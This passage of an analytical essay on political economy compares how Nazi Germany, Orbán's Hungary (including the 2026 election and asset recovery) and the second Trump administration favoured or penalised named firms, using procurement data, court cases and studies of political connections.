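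How much open access Germany lost in the economy depends on how free firms remained. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that private property in industry remained meaningful. The state rationed materials and issued licences, but firms could still largely choose what to make and where to invest. Even for war-related projects, officials usually offered firms a choice of contracts instead of giving orders, partly because they thought private owners would be more efficient. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, puts more weight on state control and treats Nazi Germany as an economy with private ownership and central planning.

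Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, calls Buchheim and Scherner's main claims half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred inducements to force, but he thinks a few harsh examples made the inducements hard to refuse. In 1933 the regime forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company. In 1934 it made private firms pay for a new company to produce synthetic fuel. In 1937 Göring took iron ore fields from the steel companies to build a state-owned rival, and overcame their resistance by threatening to prosecute their leaders for economic sabotage.

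Hayes also objects that Buchheim and Scherner look mainly at projects the government wanted and neglect those that firms wanted but the government blocked. A company with large cash reserves could still be unable to build a factory, because officials controlled the steel, machinery and labour. The government also capped dividends and raised the tax on company profits from 20 percent in 1935 to 55 percent in 1942.

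The executives' own views support Hayes. In October 1938 Göring threatened to appoint a commissioner with the power to seize parts of industry unless it earned another billion marks from exports. According to the record of a meeting of steel and coal executives that month, probably written by Ernst Poensgen of the country's largest steel company, business "never has been in such danger as today". Firms usually feared losing their markets to a more cooperative competitor even more than nationalisation, and only a few had to lose their property for the rest to change their plans.

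The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Hayes suggests. A non-Jewish owner who made what the government wanted could keep his firm, sign contracts and earn good profits. His private property survived, but it had become a privilege that depended on his ancestry and his usefulness. No independent court or opposition party could protect him if the government changed its mind.

This affects how a spared group should judge its risk in Weingast's game. A business owner in 1933 might have thought he had almost no chance of being next, since the government was attacking Communists, unions and Jews. He would have had little reason to help them. But the closure removed the institutions that made his position safe, so his risk rose after he had lost the means to resist. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen was one of the party's earliest large donors, but the government confiscated his property when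 he opposed the war in 1939 and fled abroad.

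## Hungary since 2010: closure without armed force

Unlike the Nazis in 1933, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won its two-thirds majority in a free election. In April 2010, Fidesz and a small ally won about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. A two-thirds majority could change any part of the constitution, so one election gave Orbán control over the rules for later elections. He governed for 16 years and then lost the election of April 2026. Hungary therefore offers a rare chance to see how much of a closure a new government can undo.

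### Rewriting the rules

Fidesz began with the Constitutional Court, which could strike down laws. Previously, the government and opposition had to agree on its judges. Fidesz used its new majority to take control of the nominations and raise the number of judges from 11 to 15. After the judges struck down a retroactive tax, it also removed most of the court's power over taxes and the budget. By 2013, Fidesz had chosen most of the judges.

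Parliament passed a new constitution in April 2011 without any opposition votes. It also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out about a tenth of them. The president of the Supreme Court, András Baka, had criticised these changes, and he lost his post. A new law required the head of the court to have spent five years as a judge in Hungary. The requirement was worded impersonally, but its immediate effect was to disqualify Baka, whose 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count.

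A new election law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrew the constituencies. It also abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could unite behind their strongest candidate. In 2014 Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 45 percent, but the party kept two-thirds of the seats.

Fidesz nominated all five members of the new Media Council, who served for nine years. Loyalists replaced independent journalists at the public broadcaster, according to the online magazine Tech Policy Press. From 2020 the government ruled partly by emergency decree, first because of the pandemic and then because of the war in Ukraine.

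Almost none of these changes required force. In 2014 police raided the office of a foundation that distributed Norwegian grants to civic groups, but such raids were unusual. People could protest, publish, emigrate and vote. Each change had a legal basis and hurt a different group, which made the consensus condition hard to meet.

### Tobacco shops, a tax and a media merger

Until 2013 about 40,000 Hungarian shops sold cigarettes. A new law, which the government presented as a way to protect children, made tobacco retail a state monopoly and reserved it for just over 5,000 licence holders. Parliament also gave them a rent by guaranteeing a higher profit margin than shops had earned before.

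Any adult with a clean record could apply for a licence, so the text of the law was fairly impersonal. But Ákos Hadházy, a Fidesz councillor in Szekszárd, revealed that local party members had gone through the list of applicants and discussed their loyalty. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated the property rights of a shopkeeper who had lost his licence without compensation.

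The government could also aim a tax at one company. In 2014 it introduced an advertising tax whose top rate fell only on RTL, a foreign-owned broadcaster with an independent news programme. The trade publication CEETV calls the tax punitive and says many saw it as an attempt to weaken the channel.

The clearest identity rule came in December 2018, just after owners friendly to the government had donated more than 400 newspapers, websites, radio stations and television channels to a new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation. A merger of that size would normally need approval from the competition authority, which would have to consult the Media Council about the effect on the range of opinion. Orbán's government decreed that this merger was of national strategic importance, so neither body reviewed it. The decree relied on a general clause of the competition act that lets the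 government exempt any merger on public-interest grounds. The Constitutional Court upheld the decree in 2020.

### Telling favouritism from success

Firms with friends in government may win public contracts because they are good at the work. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, tested this explanation using a change in the law. From 2011, public buyers who expected a contract to be worth less than 25 million forints (then about $90,000) could invite as few as three firms of their choice instead of holding an open auction.

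Szucs studied about 51,000 non-construction contracts from 2009 to 2014. After the reform, a large new cluster of contracts appeared just below the 25 million limit. Some buyers were evidently shrinking their purchases to avoid the auction. The cluster was larger when a firm with ties to the governing party took part. Szucs identified these ties by comparing the owners, managers and board members of the 500 largest contractors with lists of election candidates, and by searching the news.

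Szucs estimates that the freedom to choose bidders raised prices by 6 to 8 percent and led to contractors that were 10 to 12 percent less productive. The raw gaps were larger. Under the invitation procedure, prices were 9 percent higher and the winning firms about 32 percent less productive than in auctions for contracts of similar size. These gaps exaggerate the harm, because corrupt or incompetent buyers may be the keenest to avoid auctions. To remove the effect of that sorting, Szucs used contracts from before the reform to estimate which purchases had moved to the new procedure. He measured productivity from accounts for 2006 to 2009, when Fidesz was in opposition and could not have inflated the profits of friendly firms.

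Buyers with more freedom paid more for worse contractors, which should not have happened if connected firms were winning on merit. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), reaches the same conclusions and adds that the procedure helped firms connected to the central government's party. This is strong evidence of favouritism in small purchases, but it does not cover the construction projects that Hungary's largest new fortunes came from.

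Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, used sales of media companies in a similar way. A newspaper's readership changes little overnight when it is sold, so audience size cannot explain a sudden change in state advertising. They found large advertising favours to connected media, which in return covered corruption in ways more favourable to the government.

According to Szeidl and Szucs's 2017 draft, a single investor at first controlled the favoured outlets, and the favours stopped when he and the government fell out. The investor was Lajos Simicska, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's former college roommate, who broke with Orbán publicly in 2015. The favours stopped even though his papers had not suddenly lost their readers.

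### Thirteen people and 15 percent of the contracts

The Corruption Research Center Budapest (CRCB), an independent institute, follows all public procurement. It tracks companies linked to 13 people close to Orbán, including his son-in-law, István Tiborcz, and his childhood friend Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter who had won no public contracts before Orbán took office. Tóth (2025) found in *EU Taxpayers’ Contribution to Building the Orbán Kleptocracy* that these companies won 0.8 percent of the value of all public contracts between 1999 and 2010, and 15.2 percent from then until 2023. According to CRCB's *Corruption Risk in Hungarian Public Procurement* (2026), their share was the same from 2011 to 2025, when they won €30.2 billion out of €198.7 billion.

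The size of the jump partly reflects how CRCB chose the 13. It drew up the list from 2017 onwards, when they were already famous for their success, and any list of leading contractors made in hindsight would show rapid growth. This selection problem affects two of CRCB's other comparisons less. Before 2010, the 13's companies had about the same odds of winning contracts as other firms, but afterwards their odds were much higher. In 2025, 71 percent of the contracts they won had attracted only one bid, compared with 29 percent for other firms.

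Newspapers have misreported that last figure. CRCB explained to The Economist that the allies won 6.6 percent of all single-bid contracts, not 71 percent. A single bid can also have an innocent cause, such as highly specialised work, but that would not easily explain why the allies' figure rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025.

Transparency International Hungary's *Tender Champions 2022* (2023) found a similar concentration, with companies linked to Mészáros and László Szíjj, another of the 13, together winning 15.5 percent of the value of tenders over three years.

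### The government's defence

Orbán's government won four elections in a row and changed the constitution by the prescribed procedure. The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026) reports that the government denied putting pressure on the media and said it met EU standards. But Hungary fell from 23rd place in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index in 2010 to 74th in 2026.

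The government could also point to evidence of open procurement. Small and medium-sized firms won 11,611 public contracts in 2025, and the value of their contracts rose by more than 20 percent (Trade Magazin, *Fewer contracts, higher value*). *Public Procurement Controls in Hungary* (Nyikos and Soós 2017) describes a special system of checks on EU-funded purchases, demanding enough to cause frequent delays. Both points are compatible with favouritism, because a government can award thousands of small contracts fairly while steering the largest ones to its friends.

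Some of Orbán's supporters openly defended the new fortunes. They argued that foreigners and former communists had acquired the best businesses after 1990, so the state had to build up a class of Hungarian owners. Such a policy could be impersonal if every Hungarian firm had the same chance to benefit. But Simicska and Mészáros were both Hungarian, and Simicska lost his business with the state when he turned against Orbán.

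### Had Hungary ever been open?

Hungary became a democracy in 1990, and voters removed the government in 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2010. People could register a company without political help. Between 2003 and 2011, public buyers awarded more than two-thirds of contracts by open auction. The CRCB found that Orbán's friends had no special advantage before 2010, which also suggests that the economy was fairly open.

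However, twenty years is short compared with the fifty that North and colleagues think a transition usually takes. Firms tied to left-wing parties had also done better under left-wing governments. Hungary would probably fail Lamoreaux and Wallis's test of having a consolidated party system. The Socialists governed until 2010, never recovered from their defeat, and have no seats in the parliament elected in 2026.

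Hungary is best described as a young open access order that partly closed. Political loyalty decided who got many licences, contracts and advertisements, and it tilted elections. But new parties could still form, and most firms could trade without needing political favours. Like Weimar Germany, Hungary had been an open access order too briefly to show much about older open access orders.

### What the European Union could limit

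EU membership kept much of the Hungarian economy open. Manufacturers could sell across Europe under rules that Orbán did not control, and unhappy Hungarians could work abroad. The government subsidized foreign carmakers, which could have built their next factory elsewhere. It imposed special taxes on banks, shops and broadcasters, which could not move their customers out of Hungary.

European courts usually ruled against the government too late. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice found that lowering judges' retirement age was discriminatory, but few of the judges got their old posts back. Klubrádió, a station critical of Orbán, lost its frequency in 2021 after regulators refused to renew its licence over minor reporting failures. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the refusal was unlawful (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*).

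Funding was the EU's strongest leverage over Orbán, but for years it had worked in his favour. EU-funded contracts made up 43 percent of what the 13 allies' companies won between 2011 and 2025. CRCB estimates that EU taxpayers overpaid by €3.6 to €6.2 billion on contracts that went to the allies or had only one bidder. The total is uncertain because it assumes that prices were 20 to 40 percent too high, a range CRCB chose after interviews with local officials.

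In 2022 the EU began withholding funds from Hungary until it improved its courts and its controls on corruption. CRCB's figures show what the companies of the 13 allies won before and after that.

| Year | EU-funded contracts (€ million) | Nationally funded contracts (€ million) | Share of all public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,793 | 2,114 | 23% |
| 2022 | 897 | 1,849 | 21% |
| 2023 | 265 | 506 | 9% |
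| 2024 | 463 | 2,208 | 20% |
| 2025 | 219 | 1,943 | 10% |

The allies' EU-funded contracts fell by 92 percent between 2021 and 2025. Part of this reflects the end of a budget period, since EU-funded contracts for all firms fell by 56 percent. But the allies' share of them also dropped, from 30 percent to 5 percent. The freeze therefore reduced the allies' EU funding but did not end the favouritism, since Hungarian taxpayers paid them almost as much in 2025 as in 2021.

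The EU also weakened its pressure on Hungary. In December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion after Hungary passed some judicial reforms. It did so a day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine, and critics suspected that the Commission had traded the money for his cooperation.

### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán, was a Fidesz insider until he broke with the party in 2024, as Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) recounts. Within two years he had made Tisza, until then a tiny party, the main opposition. With nearly all votes counted, Tisza led Fidesz by 53.6 percent to 37.8 percent, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. Turnout was a record 79.6 percent, and Orbán conceded the same night.

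Fidesz had designed the election system to favour the largest party, which in 2026 was Tisza. bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) reports that Tisza won 141 of 199 seats, or 71 percent. The system gives the winner of each constituency extra votes towards the national list, but Tisza would have reached two-thirds of the seats without this rule, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

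Orbán's supporters can fairly say that an autocrat would not have left so quietly. But his favouritism lasted through three elections before he lost one, and the opposition had to win by almost 16 points to gain the power to undo it. With a narrow majority, Magyar would have governed under Orbán's constitution and alongside a president and judges whom Fidesz had chosen.

The result fits poorly with the theory that durable parties keep an order open. A party that hardly anyone had heard of in 2023 defeated Fidesz after the old opposition parties had failed to do so for 16 years. The freedom to form new organisations mattered more in Hungary than the strength of existing ones. Fidesz had made it harder for its rivals to raise money and reach voters, but it never took away their right to compete.

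### What came back quickly and what did not

Privileges that depended on steady state funding disappeared first. State advertising almost vanished after the election, according to Átlátszó's *As State Billions Have Dried Up, Fidesz's Media Empire Is Shrinking*. By June the media foundation's publisher, Mediaworks, was closing its tabloid, turning its main daily into a weekly and preparing to dismiss nearly 200 people. The tabloid's daily sales had already fallen from about 70,000 copies in 2015 to 13,000, so it had been relying on public money to survive.

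Breaking up a captured media market does not by itself create an independent one, and the collapse also hurt the opposition press. Népszava, a left-leaning daily more than 150 years old, had relied on government advertising too. It stopped printing in May after Mediaworks' printing company ended its contract.

Changing the institutions took only a few months because Tisza could amend the constitution. In June parliament dissolved the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had investigated journalists and civic groups (International Press Institute, 2026). A new media law ended the terms of the Media Council's members and the heads of public broadcasting, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had refused to do. The office investigates fraud against the EU budget.

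A constitutional amendment in July removed the president, Tamás Sulyok, and restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended four judges' terms. In August parliament elected Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had removed, as president.

Orbán had used similar methods, ending the terms of officials he disliked with a two-thirds majority and removing judges with an age limit. The strongest argument for Magyar's version is that the same amendment limits his own power. It restores the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and lets the court elect its own president. It also reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, so a future government could change more of what Tisza passes.

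Some rules from the Orbán years remain. Parliament turned emergency decrees that would have lapsed on 13 May into ordinary statutes, as DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) notes. One of these statutes keeps at zero the advertising tax that once hit RTL.

Wealth is proving much harder to recover. The July amendment created an office to trace and reclaim public assets, and other state agencies must cooperate with it or risk a fine, according to CMS's *Three Recent Developments Shaping Hungary’s Competition and State Aid Framework*. Pester Lloyd's *Kassensturz in Budapest* (2026) reports that by August the government had cancelled contracts and received its first repayments. Mészáros had returned the equivalent of 150 million Czech crowns, about 0.14 percent of his 107 billion crown fortune, based on figures in Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu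 150 milionů* (2026). In December investigators said they had found more than €20 million buried in a forest and were pursuing Orbán's brother, according to Euronews' *'Nobody is immune' warns Hungary's asset recovery boss* (2026).

Nobody knows how much there is to recover. Anna Unger, the head of the office, puts the stolen public wealth at 20 to 60 trillion forints, or roughly €57 to €170 billion (Budai, 2026, *Unger Anna szerint 20–60 ezer milliárd forint lehet az ellopott közvagyon*). The upper figure approaches the total value of all public contracts that CRCB recorded in 15 years. CRCB estimates overpricing in public procurement at €11 to €19 billion. Unger may also be counting land, loans and companies, but her range is too wide to be used to judge whether the recovery succeeds.

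Some of the owners who prospered under Orbán have tried to placate the new government, but Magyar has ruled out a deal, according to Money.pl's *Oligarchowie Orbana chcą udobruchać nową władzę* (2026). In a limited access order, a new ruler would have good reason to accept such a deal. His refusal is a good sign, but it carries the risk that the government will punish its predecessor's allies selectively. Magyar Nemzet, the foundation's main newspaper, already accuses the government of taking revenge on firms linked to its predecessor, as Republika English's *Hungary* (2026) reports. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making that accusation, but recovering assets from named people is impersonal only if independent courts apply the same standard to everyone, including businesses friendly to Tisza.

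## The United States since 2025: favours and penalties for named firms

The United States is the oldest large open access order, although its transition ended only in the late nineteenth century. Its recent history can therefore show how an old order behaves under pressure, which Weimar Germany and Hungary had been open too briefly to show. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration has penalised particular law firms, taken stakes in some companies and negotiated tariff relief with others. It has done most of this through executive orders and private agreements, which a court or a later president can undo more easily than a constitution like Orbán's.

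| Measure | Whom it names | Legal basis | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-firm orders | Individual firms | Presidential control of clearances, buildings and contracts | District courts blocked all four contested orders; appeal heard in May 2026 |
| Intel stake | Intel | Grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a defence programme | Shareholder suit moved to federal court in April 2026 |
| US Steel "golden share" | US Steel | National security review of foreign takeovers | Part of the company's charter, with no end date |
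| Share of chip sales to China | Nvidia and AMD, then a class of advanced chips | No published rule at first, then a national security tariff | Tariff replaced the original deal in January 2026 |
| Worldwide tariffs | Countries, with exemptions for goods and some firms | Emergency powers, then two sections of the Trade Act of 1974 | Supreme Court rejected the first basis; new tariffs began in July 2026 |

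### The orders against law firms

In the spring of 2025 Trump signed orders against several large law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) explains that the orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel their government contracts. Companies with federal contracts also had to disclose whether they had hired the firms, which gave them a reason to switch lawyers to protect those contracts.

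These orders are clearly identity rules, since each one names its target. Four firms sued, and all four won. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington wrote that no earlier president had issued such an order against a law firm. Two judges appointed by George W. Bush also ruled for Jenner & Block and WilmerHale. By the time of *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court that had ruled on one of the orders had permanently blocked it in full.

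Nine other firms made deals with Trump instead, promising about $940 million in free legal work for causes he supported. Paul Weiss settled within a week of the order against it. Its chairman told staff that rival firms had been trying to recruit its clients and lawyers while it was in trouble.

Weingast's game helps to explain why some firms fought and others settled. In the original version, a lone challenger always fails. An independent court changes this, because one firm can win without anyone else's help. Suppose that the order would cost a firm 3, that suing costs *c*, and that the firm has a probability *q* of winning. If it sues, it expects to lose *c* + 3(1 − *q*). If it gives in, it loses 3. It should therefore sue when

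*q* > *c*/3.

If suing costs 1, a one-in-three chance of winning is enough to justify it. If clients start to leave during the case, the cost, *c*, might rise to 2, and the firm needs a two-in-three chance. At 3, suing isn't worthwhile even if the firm is certain to win. A settlement that costs less than 3 makes suing even less attractive. A firm could therefore believe the order was illegal and still settle. Other law firms raised the cost of suing by taking its clients.

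The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals on 2 March 2026 but reversed that decision within a day. Defending the orders, government lawyer Abhishek Kambli argued that "Courts cannot tell the President what to say", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* (2026). He described the firms as national security risks that had discriminated in hiring. The appeals court heard the case on 14 May. An observer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the government had the best chance of reviving the part on security clearances, where courts usually defer to presidents.

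By then, the firms had the support of 21 states and 239 former judges, among others (Law360, *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr LLP v. Executive Office*). The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a pro-market group that often opposes regulation, also backed them. WLF (2026) argued that the orders made success in the legal market depend on political favour, and that a later administration could use the same power against lawyers for energy companies. The consensus condition requires people whom Trump has spared to reason this way and see themselves as possible targets.

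The orders have nevertheless changed law firms' behaviour. The legal writer David Lat found that large firms were mostly absent from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies, as Masnick (2026) recounts in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*. Small firms have taken many of these cases because they fear retribution less, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*. People who want to challenge the government can still find a lawyer but have fewer to choose from.

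### Shares in companies

In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9 percent of the company. The government paid with $5.7 billion in grants it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and $3.2 billion it had promised under a programme for secure military chips.

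The price was $20.47 a share, or $8.9 billion in total. By the spring of 2026 the shares were worth about $36 billion and the government had announced no plan to sell them, according to The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The government's stake in Intel is both a penalty and a favour. Existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company, and one of them, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that he calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure. But the government also now profits when Intel does well, while it regulates and buys from Intel's competitors. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) wondered whether other companies might order more Intel chips to please the president.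 If those companies did, Intel would gain a rent without any rule granting it.

Intel is the best-known of many such deals. *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, counts about 30, including one with the nuclear company Westinghouse and others with obscure mineral start-ups. It criticises the administration for stretching federal law to justify them and welcomes the Intel lawsuit because Congress has not pushed back.

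The government's share in US Steel gives it more control but no profits. When Trump approved the company's sale to the Japanese firm Nippon Steel in June 2025, he obtained a "golden share", a single share with veto rights. US Steel needs consent to move its headquarters, change its name, shift production abroad or close certain plants. These powers belong to Trump by name while he is president, then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but it reversed course after the administration threatened to use its veto.

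In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

In January 2026 the administration replaced this arrangement with a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so an import tariff could collect the money without formally taxing exports. The new rule is more impersonal because it describes products instead of naming companies. But only a few firms make such chips, and each sale to China still needs a licence that officials can refuse.

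### Tariffs by negotiation

In April 2025 Trump set tariffs on nearly every country under a 1977 emergency-powers law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law did not let him impose any tariffs (DLA Piper, *US Supreme Court holds IEEPA does not authorize tariffs*, 2026). The majority, which included Trump appointees Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, held that tariffs are a form of taxation, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

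Four days later a 10 percent tariff took effect under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that allows such tariffs for 150 days unless Congress extends them. It expired on 24 July, according to Elevate GA's *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026). The administration then introduced tariffs on 60 economies under another section of the act, saying that these economies do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. PPAI's *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker* (2026) also describes a tariff on drones with lower rates for the European Union, Japan and several other partners. The president can still set tariffs country by country, even though the Court stopped the earlier ones as illegal.

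A tariff that charges every importer of Japanese drones the same rate is impersonal toward American firms. Exemptions for particular firms can turn it into an identity rule. In September 2025, Pfizer obtained three years of relief from planned tariffs on medicines after promising Trump lower prices and new American investment. Most other large drugmakers then made similar deals.

The exemptions from the tariffs of April 2025 mostly covered types of goods rather than particular firms, and it is harder to trace how they came about. One covered PET resin, the plastic used in drinks bottles. ProPublica found that Reyes Holdings, a large Coca-Cola bottler, had hired the lobbying firm of Brian Ballard, a major Trump fundraiser whose former staff include the White House chief of staff. Every importer of the resin benefited, including firms with no such lobbyist, and the timing doesn't prove that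 the lobbying worked.

In February 2026 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Chris Van Hollen, complained that officials were granting tariff exemptions behind closed doors to companies in favour with the White House. They asked how small firms without a presence in Washington could apply, according to NPR's *Trump grants tariff breaks to 'politically connected' companies, Senate Dems say* (2026). An exemption is hardly open to all firms if some can't find out how to apply for it.

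### Whether donations predict favours

The best evidence comes from Trump's first term. Companies hurt by the tariffs on Chinese goods that began in 2018 could apply for exemptions, and the government published the applications. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 7,015 applications to the applicants' political spending in the 2016 election cycle. Officials approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6 percent.

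A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's donations to Republicans, measured against its assets, raised its chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. A typical applicant's chance would therefore rise from 14.6 to about 18.5 percent with the Republican donations, or fall to about 11.2 percent with the Democratic ones. Lobbying raised the chance by 2.15 points.

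The penalty for Democratic donors is the most important of these results. Political ties might help a firm innocently, by giving it a chance to explain its problem to officials, but it is hard to see why donating to the other party would weaken its case. The results held when Fotak and colleagues allowed for differences between states, left out particular industries and controlled for the number of jobs at stake.

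The favouritism had limits, since applications that met the official criteria were also more likely to succeed. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without any political spending there would have been about 928 approvals instead of 1,022. The difference is a net figure, in which approvals that donors gained are partly offset by approvals that others lost. Firms also choose whether to donate, and those that give to Republicans may differ from other firms in ways the study could not measure.

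Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals in a separate programme for steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department ran that programme, overseen by an inspector general, while the China programme had no effective oversight. Two programmes are too few to prove that oversight explains the different results, but they fit the idea that officials favour their friends more when nobody is checking.

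A second study, *Section 301 and politics* by Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, found that applications were 10 percent more likely to be approved in counties where the Republican share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher. This could reflect an effort to please voters more than to reward donors.

Nobody can repeat this test properly for the tariffs of 2025, because in the early months there was no formal process and so no public list of companies that asked for exemptions and didn't get them. ProPublica's *Trump’s Tariff Exemptions Benefit Politically Connected Companies* points out that published applications had let researchers detect the earlier bias. Campaign Legal Center's *Trump’s Corrupt Transactions* (2026) collects many cases in which donors or companies that settled lawsuits with Trump later received official benefits. But a list of alleged favours leaves out the donors who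 got nothing and the firms that did well without donating, so it can't show that ties predict favours.

Share prices provide an indirect test. *How CEO donations drive stock prices* (Koch and Schiereck, 2025) covers companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most of the American stock market. In the five days after the 2024 election, firms with Republican-leaning chief executives gained 3.5 percentage points more than firms with Democratic-leaning ones, after adjusting for the market's overall movement. Ferguson and Voth found that Nazi-connected firms outperformed others by 5 to 8 percent in early 1933.

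The two gaps measure investors' expectations, which could be wrong, and the gaps may have different causes. Republican executives may be more common in industries that expected to gain from lower taxes or lighter regulation, which are general policies. Such gaps also aren't new. *Politics and Finance* (2025), a survey of earlier research, concludes that political ties generally create substantial value for shareholders. To show that the United States has moved towards limited access, researchers would need to find that ties became more valuable after 2025 than under earlier presidents.

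In cryptocurrency, favours are hard to separate from policy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cryptocurrency Markets Reveal the Price of Political Patronage* (2025) reports that bitcoin rose 5.63 percent more than expected when Trump met industry leaders just after his victory. The industry had spent about $200 million on campaigns. The article found no such link between bitcoin and political sentiment from day to day, so the evidence comes from only a few dates. More favourable rules can also benefit everyone who owns cryptocurrency, including people who gave nothing to campaigns.

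### The administration's case and its precedents

Officials defend the government's stakes in companies as a better deal for taxpayers. The Biden administration had promised Intel grants without asking for shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America should get "the benefit of the bargain", as Fortune reported. This argument has some force, since Intel's share price has risen and the public's stake is now worth about four times what the government put in. Officials also say the country cannot rely on Taiwan for advanced chips or let a foreign owner close its steel mills.

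However, a good return does not make a rule impersonal. The government could have asked every company that received a CHIPS grant for shares on the same terms. Instead, officials said they did not plan to ask companies that were increasing their American investment, such as TSMC and Micron. That may be sensible industrial policy, but it leaves officials to decide which companies have invested enough.

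The closest precedent is the financial crisis. In 2008 and 2009 the government took shares in banks, the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors. It sold its General Motors shares by the end of 2013 and lost about $10 billion on the company. These rescues also went to particular firms, but Congress had created a fund for them, and the companies were in danger of collapse. Intel was struggling in 2025 but was not about to fail.

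During the Second World War the government went much further, telling factories what to make and seizing some that refused. Congress authorised most of these controls, and the government lifted them after the war. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such authority, the Supreme Court made him give them back. These precedents show that an open access order can survive a period of heavy intervention in named firms. But each intervention took place during a temporary emergency, and Congress or the courts set limits on it, whereas the golden share has no end date.

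Supporters of the law-firm orders say the orders correct an earlier bias. Trump accuses the Biden administration of using prosecutors against him. He also accuses large firms of helping his enemies and favouring minorities in hiring. If firms did discriminate, the government could pursue all of them under general laws. A more recent order takes a similar approach, requiring all federal contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to block it, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. Courts have been stricter with the orders that single out a firm.

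### Courts, states and voters

The administration has lost other important cases. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area, and the same day a district judge stopped him from revoking the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers (AP, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). In August 2026 an appeals court kept the government from freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants (Law360, *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*).

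But Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports that, over about a year, the Supreme Court sided with the administration more than 75 percent of the time when it considered second-term policies at an early stage. Those decisions often let a policy continue while the lawsuit against it proceeds. Neither figure is much evidence about judicial independence unless we know how strong the cases were. Still, a captured court would be unlikely to strike down the president's main economic policy, and the German and Hungarian governments had no comparable defeat once they had consolidated power.

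State governments have also resisted. Illinois brought the National Guard case, and a dozen states joined small importers in challenging the tariffs. States have their own lawyers, taxes and police, and the president cannot dismiss their governors. This independence has protected opponents of the national government since 2025, but after 1877 it protected local rulers in the South from a national government that might have enforced equal rights.

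States also run elections, and both parties have used that power. In 2025 Texas redrew its congressional districts at Trump's urging to help Republicans, and California's voters approved a new map to help Democrats. Retaliation between durable parties may limit what either can gain, but it also gives voters in both states fewer competitive elections.

The November 2026 midterm elections covered the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, but not the presidency. A Congress that opposes Trump can hold hearings, demand documents on tariff exemptions and withhold money. To ban equity stakes or orders against named firms, it would have to pass a law that he could veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The midterms can therefore make favouritism more visible and more difficult without ending it.

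### What the expert ratings measure

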